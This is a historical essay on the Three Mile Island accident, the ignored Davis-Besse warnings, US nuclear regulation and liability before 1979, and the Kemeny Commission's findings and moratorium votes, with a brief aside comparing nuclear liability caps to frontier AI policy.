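# Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

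## Nuclear power in the United States before 1979

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station on an island in Pennsylvania's Susquehanna River, lost much of its cooling water, and a large part of its fuel melted. By the end of the year, a presidential commission had reported on the accident, and the electric utilities that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect one another's plants and share reports of failures. The industry was then about twenty years old and had sixty-five plants on line. Utilities owned and ran the plants, vendors designed the reactors, and a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licensed and inspected the plants.

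### How a pressurized-water reactor works

A nuclear plant makes electricity much as a coal plant does, by boiling water and sending the steam through a turbine. The heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The uranium is in pellets that fill thousands of thin metal tubes called fuel rods, which make up the core. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others, and operators regulate this chain reaction with control rods, which contain an element such as boron that absorbs neutrons. Driving all the control rods into the core stops fission within seconds. This shutdown, called a trip or a scram, happens automatically when instruments detect, for example, excessive pressure.

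In early 1979, about two-thirds of American plants, including both at Three Mile Island, were pressurized-water reactors. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes this design as two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, pumps push about 90,000 gallons a minute past the fuel rods, which heat the water to about 600 degrees Fahrenheit. The water stays liquid at that temperature only because it is kept at about 2,200 pounds per square inch, 150 times atmospheric pressure. It then flows through the steam generators, where it heats the water of the secondary loop without mixing with it. The secondary water boils, drives the turbine, condenses and returns to the steam generators. This separation keeps the primary water, which becomes mildly radioactive in the core, away from the turbine. The two loops need about a hundred support systems, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*,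 so the operators had a lot to watch.

The pressurizer, a tall tank that holds water with a cushion of steam above it, controls the pressure in the primary loop. Steam compresses far more easily than water, so the cushion absorbs swings in pressure. Electric heaters raise the pressure by making more steam, and sprays of water lower it by condensing some. If the pressure climbs too fast for the sprays, a relief valve on top of the tank opens automatically and should close once the pressure has dropped. A relief valve that sticks open is in effect a hole in the primary loop, which operators can close off by shutting a separate block valve. The control room at Three Mile Island had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core, so operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer.

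Loss of water is dangerous even after a scram. Fission stops, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. At shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the reactor's previous heat output. The reactor that failed could generate about 900 megawatts of electricity, and such a plant makes roughly three times as much heat as electricity, so its decay heat at shutdown could be nearly 190 megawatts. Operators cannot switch this heat off. It fades over hours and days, and it can melt the fuel unless water carries it away.

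When the pressure in the primary loop falls too low, emergency high-pressure injection pumps start automatically and force in cooling water. At Three Mile Island, two of these pumps delivered a total of about 1,000 gallons a minute, enough to replace the water that would escape through a relief valve stuck open. If the outside power supply fails, diesel generators on the site can run emergency pumps, according to the NRC's public account of the design. If cooling still fails, the metal of the fuel rods, the thick steel vessel around the core and a containment building of steel and concrete stand between the radioactive material and the public. The industry called this layering of safeguards defense in depth.

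### Utilities, vendors and the regulator

Metropolitan Edison, a utility with about 350,000 customers, operated Three Mile Island and was one of three subsidiaries of a holding company, General Public Utilities. Metropolitan Edison held the license, employed the operators and was responsible for day-to-day safety. Babcock and Wilcox designed and supplied both reactors. It was the smallest of the four American reactor vendors, after Westinghouse, General Electric and Combustion Engineering. A separate architect-engineer designed the rest of each plant, and the two units had different ones. The owners had first planned the second unit for New Jersey and moved it when its design was already far along. As a result, even neighboring reactors from the same vendor differed, and no single company knew everything about either.

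A utility needed one permit from the NRC to build a plant and a separate license to run it. The agency's staff and an independent committee of reactor experts reviewed the design at each stage. The second unit at Three Mile Island received its operating license in February 1978, four years after Metropolitan Edison had applied. The NRC also examined the operators and required them to renew their licenses every two years. Many operators came from the Navy's nuclear submarines, and those at Three Mile Island scored above the national average. But according to Walker, the courses and tests focused on routine tasks, minor malfunctions and memorization, and did little to prepare operators for problems the manuals did not cover.

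The NRC was only four years old in 1979. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had worked since 1954 under a law that required it both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. A dispute over emergency cooling showed how these duties conflicted. Until the mid-1960s, designers had relied on the containment building to hold whatever a melted core released. But vendors were soon selling designs of up to 1,100 megawatts when the largest reactors in operation produced 200 or less, and in 1967 an expert group concluded that a melting core in a large plant could breach the containment. Safety in large plants therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at scale. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested it on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency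 supply, but about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break and never reached the core.

The result showed that the methods used to predict how real systems would behave were unreliable. It did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in size, design and the paths the water took. The commission was under pressure from Congress to license plants faster and had been diverting money from safety research to a new type of reactor. It tried to keep the tests quiet and quickly issued interim rules, but news of the tests leaked. Public hearings followed in 1972 and 1973. Over 125 days of hearings, several members of the commission's staff, along with researchers at its laboratories, said they doubted that the rules were strict enough. The final rules, issued in December 1973, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal of the fuel rods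 in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees and tightened the requirements for the computer models.

By then almost everyone wanted the agency broken up, including its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, and much of the industry, which hoped that a separate regulator would restore public confidence and issue licenses sooner. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the agency in two, on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over regulation and opened on January 19, 1975, while research and development went to an agency that Congress merged into the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

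The split removed the conflict of interest in law, but nearly all of the NRC's staff of about 2,000 came from the old commission's regulatory side, as Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, had warned the Senate they would. The staff kept their old habits, and the new agency went on giving most of its attention to licensing new plants and to reactor design. The critics' warnings had still led to a stricter cooling rule and a new regulator before any American power reactor had seriously harmed the public.

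### Local monopolies and a cap on liability

In 1979, American households bought electricity from the utility that served their area. Because the utility had no competitor, a state commission set its prices at a level meant to cover its operating costs and give it a reasonable return on its rate base, the capital it had invested in its plants. A new plant earned its owner money only once it entered the rate base. The second reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $700 million. Metropolitan Edison declared it in commercial operation on December 30, 1978, in time to secure certain rate and tax benefits for that year. The declaration was unrelated to the NRC's judgment of the plant's safety.

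Under this arrangement, a utility in Pennsylvania and one in Ohio did not compete for the same households, which mattered for INPO's later work. Their engineers could tell each other how a valve had failed without giving away anything either company could have sold. The main obstacles to sharing were effort and expense, and in the late 1970s utilities had little money to spare. The oil crisis had driven up fuel prices and interest rates and slowed the growth in demand, and reactor orders fell from forty-four in 1973 to a total of eleven in the four years from 1975 to 1978.

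Private companies hesitated to enter the nuclear business in the 1950s partly because a single disaster could ruin them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) describes the argument made at the time that neither utilities nor reactor suppliers would commercialize the technology without a limit on their liability. Congress set a limit in the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the limit helped attract private investment in nuclear power. In the mid-1970s it was $560 million per accident, of which private insurers covered $125 million and the government covered the remaining $435 million.

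Congress amended the Act in 1975 so that the reactor owners would gradually take over the government's share. Once the private insurance runs out, every owner of a large reactor pays an equal "retrospective premium" toward the damage, whoever caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put these premiums at up to $165.9 million per reactor, for a total of about $16.3 billion per accident. The cap on liability weakens a company's reason to take care, because it limits what the company would pay for harm to others. But the common pool gives each company a reason to care how others run their plants, since it would have to help pay for their accidents. The Act covers only claims by the public, so a utility that wrecked its own reactor could not use it to recover the cost of the reactor.

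### How little one plant learned from another

Utilities had to report unplanned events to the NRC, some at once and others within thirty days, and they had their own voluntary system for recording failed components. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, examined both systems in *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, published on January 26, 1979, two months before the accident. GAO counted about 3,000 reports to the NRC from the country's plants in 1977. As many as four NRC offices might look at a single report, but the NRC had never specified what analysis they should do or how often, and each office left the decision to individual reviewers.

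One of the auditors' examples concerns the shock absorbers that keep vibration from cracking pipes. In 1973 federal inspectors found many of them out of order at two plants. Officials at headquarters then searched past reports and discovered that the problem had been widespread for some time. The utilities had reported it, but nobody had put the reports together.

The industry's own database was worse. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, had set it up in the early 1970s to make components more reliable. The owners of fifty-five of the fifty-eight eligible plants had joined, but joining committed them to very little. The NRC compared the database with utilities' reports to the agency and found that they had entered only about 20 percent of the failures they should have. The NRC's explanation was that the main benefit would be better plants in the future, and many utilities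 had no plans to build another. Cost alone cannot explain the missing entries, since GAO put it at $200,000 to $250,000 per plant to start and about $50,000 a year afterwards, which was little compared with the price of a reactor.

President Carter had asked the NRC in April 1977 to make participation compulsory. The industry objected that this would turn its own tool into the regulator's, and the NRC's staff were not convinced that it was necessary. GAO also thought a mandate would be hard to justify, because it would be expensive, would overlap with the existing reports and, GAO expected, would improve safety only a little. It recommended a formal rulemaking to settle the matter. GAO's position was sensible given the evidence available in January 1979, and it shows that even auditors who were critical of the NRC thought the case for compulsory sharing was weak.

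A frightening event could bring a quicker but narrow response. At the federal Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, workers looked for air leaks by holding a lighted candle to gaps in a wall. They had started small fires this way before and put them out. On March 22, 1975, the flame ignited a foam sealant, and the fire burned for about seven hours. It destroyed about 2,000 electrical cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling and part of another's. Other equipment kept both cores covered, and no radiation escaped. The NRC promptly began work on new fire rules. Its review had also found that the plant's staff were poorly prepared to fight a fire, and county officials learned of the emergency only after it was over, but the agency did not pursue training or emergency planning as problems that other plants might share. Walker, a historian on the NRC's staff,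 adds that less dramatic events seldom had any effect beyond the plant where they occurred. Agency officials knew they should study operating experience systematically but could not see how to do so without many more staff and much more money.

Nine months after Three Mile Island, the utilities had set up and were funding an institute to learn from one another's failures. They had known about these failures for years but had barely filled in the forms for reporting them. Earlier warnings had already led to the cooling rule and the creation of the NRC, which leaves the question of what an accident can bring about that a warning cannot.

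The other question is whether the result can be copied for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, face predictions of catastrophic harm that has not yet happened. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) regard nuclear power as the closest parallel among the four industries they study, and they argue that discussion of liability has to start when a risk becomes visible, before the harm. They take the Price-Anderson Act as evidence that a cap on liability can lead companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The American record before 1979 gives that claim little support. A cap protected utilities for more than twenty years, and they still left about four-fifths of their component failures out of their own database. Congress had not, however, made the cap conditional on their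 reporting those failures. Something other than the cap changed their behavior after March 1979, and an AI industry that wanted the same result would need to know what it was.

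## The accident at Three Mile Island and the warning of 1977

The accident started with a minor fault outside the nuclear part of the plant. Just after 4:00 a.m. on Wednesday, March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island was running at 97 percent of full power, and workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The pumps that feed this water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically. Plants are designed to withstand a loss of feedwater, but about half the core melted because a valve stuck open and the operators, following their training, turned down the pumps that would have kept the core covered with water. Operators at an Ohio plant had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, and several engineers had tried to get the other plants warned.

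### The first sixteen hours

Without feedwater, the steam generators stopped drawing heat from the primary loop. The water in the loop heated up and expanded, and its pressure rose. Three seconds after the pumps stopped, the relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as its designers intended. Five seconds later the control rods dropped into the core and fission stopped. The pressure fell again, and at about thirteen seconds the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and coolant began to escape from the primary loop.

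In the control room, the light for that valve went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, according to the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) by the Kemeny Commission, which the mathematician John Kemeny led. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which was a sign of a leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and the operators had grown used to high readings there. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, and some of the most useful gauges were on the back of the control panel.

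Backup feedwater pumps had started at once, but someone had left the valves on their lines shut, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. An operator then noticed the closed valves and opened them. The delay probably made little difference to the core, but it distracted the crew while the leak continued.

About two minutes into the accident, the emergency injection pumps started automatically. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, which they called "going solid", because without the cushion of steam a small change in temperature could cause a damaging jump in pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators shut one off and cut the total flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not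 have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The water level in the pressurizer was rising because of the leak. As the pressure dropped, water in the hot core began to boil, and the steam pushed water from the rest of the loop into the pressurizer. Devanney's *A Little Background* explains that the pipe between the loop and the pressurizer dipped and rose again like the trap under a sink, so water could get through but steam from the core could not. So the gauge read full while the core was losing its coolant. Devanney is a fierce critic of the NRC, but his account of the training relies on the official inquiries. The operators had practiced on a simulator in which pressure and water level always rose and fell together. If a trainee let the pressurizer fill, the simulator stopped.

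For the first hour, the four large pumps that circulate the primary water kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core, which was enough to cool it. The mixture made the pumps shake violently, so the operators shut off two at 5:14 a.m. and the other two at 5:41 to save them from damage. The steam and water then separated, and soon after 6:00 the top of the core was dry. The zirconium alloy of the fuel rods grew hot enough to react with the steam. The reaction released hydrogen and more heat.

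A shift supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve, and at 6:22 the crew closed the block valve behind it. This stopped the leak after two hours and twenty-two minutes, but the crew did not yet know that the core needed refilling. Managers declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00 and, at 7:24, a general emergency, which meant a possible danger to the public. At about 1:50 p.m. hydrogen that had escaped into the containment building burned, and the pressure there jumped by 28 pounds per square inch. People in the control room heard a thud, but most did not realize what it was. At 7:50 p.m. the operators restarted one of the large pumps and restored a steady flow of water through the core.

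Nobody knew that evening how badly the core was damaged, and estimates stayed too low for years. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission estimated that about 90 percent of the fuel rods had burst or cracked and that several feet of the upper core had collapsed. It could cite only two analyses of how much fuel had melted. An NRC study suggested somewhere between none and a few tons, and Argonne National Laboratory doubted even this. When engineers lowered cameras into the vessel in the 1980s, they found a large cavity where the top of the core had been. About half of the core had melted, and some 20 tons had run down to the bottom of the steel vessel, which did not fail.

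### Five days of conflicting advice

On Wednesday morning Metropolitan Edison told state officials that no radiation had left the site. William Scranton, the lieutenant governor, repeated to reporters that everything was under control. By the afternoon he had learned of radiation releases, and he told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe. Thursday was calmer. Walker's chapter on that day takes its title from an assurance that the danger was over "for people off site".

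On Friday morning operators vented gas from a tank in the auxiliary building through a pipe they knew leaked. A helicopter above the plant's stack measured 1,200 millirem an hour. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose; Americans then received about 100 a year from natural sources.) By coincidence, NRC staff in Maryland had just calculated that a hypothetical release could give people on the ground a dose of the same size. They took the reading as confirmation and recommended that the state evacuate people downwind. But the reading came from directly above the stack, and the gas thinned out quickly as it spread.

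Governor Richard Thornburgh, who had been in office for ten weeks, doubted the recommendation and telephoned Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman. Hendrie at first thought people nearby needed only to stay indoors. Later that morning Thornburgh asked about pregnant women, and Hendrie said he would want his wife out of the area if she were pregnant. At about 12:30 p.m. the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and he closed the schools there.

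By the weekend, a bubble of gas, mostly hydrogen and about 1,000 cubic feet in volume, had collected at the top of the reactor vessel. Engineers worried that it would expand and push water off the core. Then some NRC analysts calculated that radiation was splitting the water in the vessel and adding oxygen to the bubble, so that it might explode within days. They had overlooked the large amount of hydrogen dissolved in the water, which combined with any oxygen as fast as it formed. Other experts pointed this out, but the staff did not settle the argument until Sunday, April 1, the day President Carter toured the control room. The Associated Press had already alarmed people on Saturday evening by reporting, based on information from the NRC in Maryland, that the bubble could explode. Harold Denton, the NRC official whom Carter had sent to the site, told reporters that there was no immediate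 danger. The bubble had nearly gone by Monday.

The governor's advice applied to a few thousand people. A telephone survey for the NRC later that year estimated that 144,000 had left, or about 39 percent of the people living within fifteen miles. Most of those who left cited confusing information as one reason. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near accident at a nuclear plant and a utility that covers up its faults, may also have played a part. It had opened on March 16 in more than six hundred theaters, and in it a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable". The nuclear industry had sent information packets to news organizations to rebut the film. Walker judges that the accident, less than two weeks after the release, magnified the film's effect. He also thinks the residents had good cause for alarm, because officials kept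 contradicting one another and some news reports exaggerated.

### Radiation, health and cost

Very little of the dangerous material escaped. The Kemeny Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, were released through April 27, and found that the primary loop alone had retained about 500,000 times as much. It reported no detectable release of long-lived cesium or strontium. The release was mostly noble gases, between 2.4 million and 13 million curies. These gases do not react with other substances, so the body does not retain them as it does iodine, and the wind disperses them.

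Researchers measure a whole population's exposure to radiation in person-rem, the sum of everyone's individual doses. On May 10, 1979, a federal group reported that the roughly two million people within fifty miles had received a total of about 3,300 person-rem. The NRC compared this with the population doses from plants operating normally in 1975, which ranged from 0.008 to 750 person-rem. The dose from the accident was more than four times the highest from any plant that year, but it averaged roughly 1.5 millirem per person, a small fraction of what people received from natural sources. The Kemeny Commission preferred a lower total of about 2,000 person-rem. By either estimate, scientists would expect about one extra death from cancer, or none, in a population where several hundred thousand people would die of cancer anyway. The commission considered mental stress the main effect on health.

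Some residents never accepted these figures. They recalled metallic tastes, reddened skin and hair loss, which would point to doses hundreds of times higher. They also had reason to question the measurements, because the monitors in the plant's stack had gone off scale early on and there were only about twenty fixed dosimeters around the site. Maureen Hatch and colleagues at Columbia University examined local cancer records and in 1990 reported no convincing evidence that the releases had affected cancer rates. Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalyzed the same data in 1997. They found that lung cancer and leukemia had risen more where the plume had probably passed, and argued that the earlier team had dismissed such patterns because it assumed the doses were low. Evelyn Talbott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh followed about 32,000 people who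 had lived within five miles of the plant, and in 2003 reported no consistent increase in cancer deaths through 1998.

The low estimates are better supported. Radiation could explain Wing's associations only if the true doses were far larger than the dosimeters recorded, and the amount of gas that escaped is uncertain by a factor of about five, not several hundred. Lung cancer also normally takes longer to appear than the few years the data covered. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed the claims of about 2,000 residents for lack of evidence that they had received harmful doses.

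The financial damage to the plant's owner was much clearer. An independent study for the Kemeny Commission put the cost at between $1.05 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could return to service in the mid-1980s. More than half of this was for electricity the company would have to buy elsewhere, and the commission warned that the total would be significantly higher if the plant was beyond repair. The reactor never ran again, and its cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, more than the reactor had cost to build. Insurers paid about $71 million for the public's claims and related litigation. A utility executive in 1980 could have learned from the accident that a meltdown could nearly ruin a plant's owner even if it hurt hardly anyone outside the plant.

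The accident is rated level 5 on the seven-point scale that governments later adopted for nuclear events, according to Wikipedia's *Three Mile Island accident*. The rating is based on the damage to the core, since the radioactive release was small.

### The same failure at Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, the new Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, was still working up to full power. Its reactor, supplied by Babcock and Wilcox, was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island. At 9:34 p.m. a valve closed by mistake and cut off the feedwater to one of the two steam generators, and a backup pump failed to deliver enough pressure to replace it. The primary water heated up, the relief valve opened, and after about two minutes the operators shut down the reactor. The relief valve stuck open. Devanney reconstructs what followed almost minute by minute.

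At three minutes the emergency pumps started automatically. At six minutes the level in the pressurizer was near the top, and the operators turned the pumps off, as they had learned to do. The pressure kept falling while the level stayed high, a combination that the simulator could not produce. At nine minutes the pressure stopped falling. A minute or so later the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realized, without knowing why, that water in the core had begun to boil and that the steam was driving water into the pressurizer. At twenty-three minutes the crew learned that the pressure in the containment building was rising, which meant a large leak, and Derivan ordered them to close the block valve. They still did not turn the emergency pumps back on.

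Davis-Besse had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so its core gave off about a tenth or less of the decay heat that the core at Three Mile Island did. Its crew also stopped the leak two hours sooner. The fuel was unharmed. There was little damage to report, which was a large part of the trouble that followed.

Earlier signs had come from Europe. In 1971 a Belgian engineer, H. Dopchie, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to ask whether it had studied a leak from the top of the pressurizer, which could raise the water level while the pressure fell. The commission thanked him politely. In August 1974 the relief valve stuck open at Beznau, a Swiss plant with a Westinghouse reactor, and the operators found the cause in about three minutes. A reader's comment under Devanney's essay, citing the NRC's inquiry into Three Mile Island, attributes this to an indicator in Beznau's control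 room that showed the valve's actual position. Westinghouse concluded that the plant's protection systems had worked properly and saw no need to tell American regulators about an event in Europe.

The Atomic Energy Commission had also paid for the Reactor Safety Study, a large statistical study of reactor accidents published in draft in 1974. The study found that small leaks were much more likely than the burst pipes on which licensing reviews concentrated, and could do just as much harm. American plants had logged more than 400 reactor-years of operation by 1979, and the Kemeny Commission noted that, on the study's figures, an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in that time. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

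### Where each warning stopped

Toledo Edison, which owned Davis-Besse, added a line to its emergency procedure requiring operators to rule out a leak, such as a stuck relief valve, before stopping the emergency pumps. The crew at Three Mile Island needed more or less the same instruction. Toledo Edison did not publicize the change, and Devanney suspects that the company did not want to draw attention to a near meltdown.

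Babcock and Wilcox was better placed to warn the utilities that owned its reactors, since it knew who they were and wrote guidance for all of them. On November 1, 1977, Joe Kelly, an engineer in its engineering department, sent colleagues a mild memo proposing that the company give its customers clearer instructions. A separate department, Nuclear Service, handled training and procedures under Don Hallman. One of Hallman's staff replied that the operators at Davis-Besse had acted correctly.

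In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, tried again. He warned that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, called the matter very serious, and supplied wording for a new instruction. A week later his group proposed revised procedures for every plant with a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. Nuclear Service did not send them out because its staff worried that operators who kept the pumps on would fill the primary loop completely and might damage it. In August Hallman passed this question to Bruce Karrasch, the manager of a third group, Plant Integration. Karrasch later testified that the memo had seemed to raise "rather routine issues" and that he had asked a subordinate to follow up, but the question was still open when the accident happened.

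Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which had ordered reactors from Babcock and Wilcox, reached the same conclusion by calculation. In 1977 he worked out on his own initiative what a small leak at the top of the pressurizer would do, and found that the rising water level could mislead operators into turning off the emergency pumps. His analysis went to Babcock and Wilcox, to the NRC and to the agency's independent committee of reactor experts. In January 1978 an NRC official described the likely mistake in an internal memo. The Kemeny Commission found that neither the company nor the agency notified the utilities.

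James Creswell came closest to getting a response. Creswell, who inspected Davis-Besse for the NRC's Chicago office, pressed superiors there and in Washington about the 1977 event for months. The agency divided its work between inspectors, who monitored operating plants, and a licensing staff, who judged whether designs were safe, and Creswell's concerns did not pass from one group to the other. By Devanney's account, Creswell flew to Washington on March 22, 1979, without telling the Chicago office, paid for the ticket himself, and put the case to two of the NRC's five commissioners. They thought it serious enough to look into further, but the accident happened six days later.

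Devanney is confident that without the accident Creswell's complaint would have met the same fate as Michelson's report. He blames the incentives of a bureaucracy, where raising a problem makes enemies and keeping quiet carries no penalty. This explanation fits the NRC reasonably well but Babcock and Wilcox less well because, as Devanney himself observes, the managers who let Dunn's memo lapse were exposing their own company to an enormous liability. They had a strong financial reason to send a one-page notice. The memos suggest a more ordinary failure, in which the people who understood the danger did not control the instructions, and those in charge of the instructions had a competing worry, no damaged reactor to point to, and no deadline. INPO's later system for sharing event reports made particular people responsible for following up such warnings.

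A notice might not have been enough. Metropolitan Edison had already ignored a complaint from one of its own operators about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and it could have ignored a letter from Babcock and Wilcox too. But the correction was short, inexpensive and easy to act on, and it concerned the one action that turned a stuck valve into a meltdown. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, on the website Atomic Insights, is a first-person account by someone who knew about the earlier event. The writer worked out from a television report that Saturday that the relief valve had stuck open, and could not believe that the plant had not known about Davis-Besse.

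The owners of Three Mile Island later sued Babcock and Wilcox for failing to warn them. The company settled for $47 million, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a small part of the owners' losses. The owners also sought $4 billion from the NRC for not passing on what it knew. The agency answered that regulating the industry did not mean certifying that a utility's designs and procedures were good enough to protect the utility's own equipment. A court sided with the NRC and held that the agency was free to decide how much information to send out. The NRC had included the loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in one of the routine monthly lists of events it mailed to every plant, but without Dunn's advice to leave the emergency pumps running.

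## The Kemeny Commission

On April 11, 1979, two weeks after the accident, President Carter signed an executive order creating a commission of up to twelve people to investigate it, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported on October 30. It found more fault with people and organizations than with equipment, asked Carter to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, and told the industry to police itself. Carter, Congress and the NRC adopted most of the recommendations at least in part, but they kept the NRC as a five-member commission.

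### Twelve members and six months

The order barred full-time employees of the executive branch from serving on the commission. Carter asked for a technical account of the accident and for assessments of the utility, the emergency response, the NRC's oversight of the plant, and how well officials had informed the public. He also asked for recommendations based on the commission's findings. He did not ask whether the United States should use nuclear power at all, and the commission did not address that question.

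Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called the members one of the most diverse groups he had worked with. Kemeny had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos as a teenager and was later a research assistant to Einstein. Thomas Pigford taught nuclear engineering at Berkeley, and Theodore Taylor was a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons. The other nine were Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona; Patrick Haggerty, a former chairman of Texas Instruments; Lloyd McBride, the president of the steelworkers' union; Russell Peterson, who led the National Audubon Society; the physician Paul Marks; the sociologist Cora Marrett; the journalist Carolyn Lewis; the lawyer Harry McPherson; and Anne Trunk, who lived near the plant.

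The commissioners first met in late April and had six months from then to report. For the first month they could not compel anyone to testify. Congress then passed a law that let the commission take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas, and Carter signed it on May 23. The staff grew to more than sixty, many of them borrowed from agencies such as NASA and the Department of Justice. They took more than 150 depositions and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. The commission held twelve days of public hearings.

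Pigford complained that the deadline gave members little chance to check the staff reports behind their findings, and some of those reports were still unfinished. Babbitt regretted that the deadline also kept the commission from establishing what had happened to information about the state of the core. Technicians at the plant seemed to have understood within hours that the core had been uncovered, yet the lieutenant governor learned nothing of this when he met company officials that afternoon.

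### People, organizations and attitudes

Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* took its headline from the commission's main conclusion. By "people" the members meant the whole system of companies and officials that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants, not only the operators who had turned down the emergency pumps.

The commission found that Metropolitan Edison lacked the knowledge, expertise and staff to operate or maintain the plant adequately. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported that boron had leaked from valves in the first reactor, which had been shut down for routine work before the accident, and formed stalactites more than a foot long. Lewis, who had arrived knowing nothing about nuclear power, toured that unit and saw large pipes with rags around them. The sight reminded Lewis of the plumbing under an old house.

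The training program met the NRC's rules, and the commission blamed both. The NRC required no minimum education for operators, and a candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the examination and still pass overall. The instructors had no more formal education than their students. Marks told a joint hearing of two congressional subcommittees on October 31 that nobody would let a poorly trained surgeon operate in a badly maintained operating room (U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident*, 1980).

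Babcock and Wilcox had not followed up its own engineers' warnings about Davis-Besse. The commission found similar failures of communication inside the utility and the NRC. The NRC had no system for spotting patterns in the problems that plants reported, and it had left safety questions common to many plants unresolved for years without setting a deadline. It also concentrated its reviews on equipment it classed as "safety-related". That class excluded both the relief valve that stuck open and the block valve behind it, because each backed up the other.

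The agency had also performed poorly during the emergency. According to Time, the commission found that the NRC's commissioners had become absorbed in the details of evacuation planning and the wording of a press release when they should have been deciding whether to seek an evacuation. Kemeny was horrified that officials had to telephone around the country to learn whether a hydrogen bubble could explode inside a reactor. He thought somebody should have done that research years earlier.

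Several people at the hearing doubted that human error could be clearly separated from problems with the equipment. Senator Gary Hart of Colorado was not much reassured to hear that the machines were fine and only the people running them were flawed. Representative James Weaver of Oregon, who had led a House task force on the accident, considered the operators highly competent and thought the plant had given them too much to grasp at once. Haggerty defended the commission's conclusion, but his testimony included some of the best evidence for Weaver's view. He told Congress that the accident would have been impossible if one panel had clearly displayed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, and the commission did recommend such a panel. If he was right, the operators needed a better instrument at least as much as better education.

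Pigford, objecting from the other side, argued that the emergency equipment had worked until people overrode it and that the containment had kept nearly all the dangerous material in. He also objected that the commission had studied one utility closely and then written about the attitudes of an industry. To his knowledge, its staff had questioned only one company unconnected with the accident, and only about the stuck valve at Beznau in Switzerland. The commission acknowledged this limit and applied its conclusion to the industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical". Babbitt believed that these institutions were typical, and that other utilities fell below even minimal standards. The GAO audit of January 1979 lends this some support, since it found that utilities across the country neglected to record their failures, but it did not examine how well they trained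 their operators or managed their plants.

### The votes on a moratorium

Serious doubts about the regulator and at least one utility raised the question of whether the country should stop approving new plants until they improved. Kemeny (1979) reported in *Supplemental View* that the members had considered three proposals for a temporary halt to construction permits. Eight of the twelve voted for at least one, but no single proposal received the seven votes needed for adoption.

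One proposal would have stopped new permits until the president and Congress had time to consider the recommendations of the commission and the other inquiries. Six members, including Kemeny, voted for it, four voted against, and two abstained. Another would have stopped new permits until the NRC adopted rules that kept new plants away from large populations. It also got six votes, but from a different group that did not include Kemeny. Kemeny told the U.S. Congress that the commission had also voted on a fixed two-year halt. He said the members easily agreed on starting a moratorium but could not agree on what should end it.

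The commissioners disagreed widely in their separate statements. Peterson, in *Supplemental View*, urged Congress and the president to enact both proposals that had received six votes. He wrote that a minority had strongly resisted anything that might delay new plants, and that the commission itself shared the assumption that nuclear power was safe enough. Pigford saw nothing in the investigation to justify a halt, and counted the final vote as eight to four against a halt. Trunk could not support a halt of undefined length because nobody had shown how it would make Three Mile Island safer. She proposed allowing two years to carry out the recommendations and putting the plant's owner on probation for five years.

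All twelve members did agree that before issuing a new construction permit or operating license, the NRC should check that the plant had the recommended safety improvements, that its owner was competent and could train operators well, and that the state and local authorities had an approved emergency plan. Kemeny thought the press had missed the importance of this recommendation and said it might prove the commission's most important.

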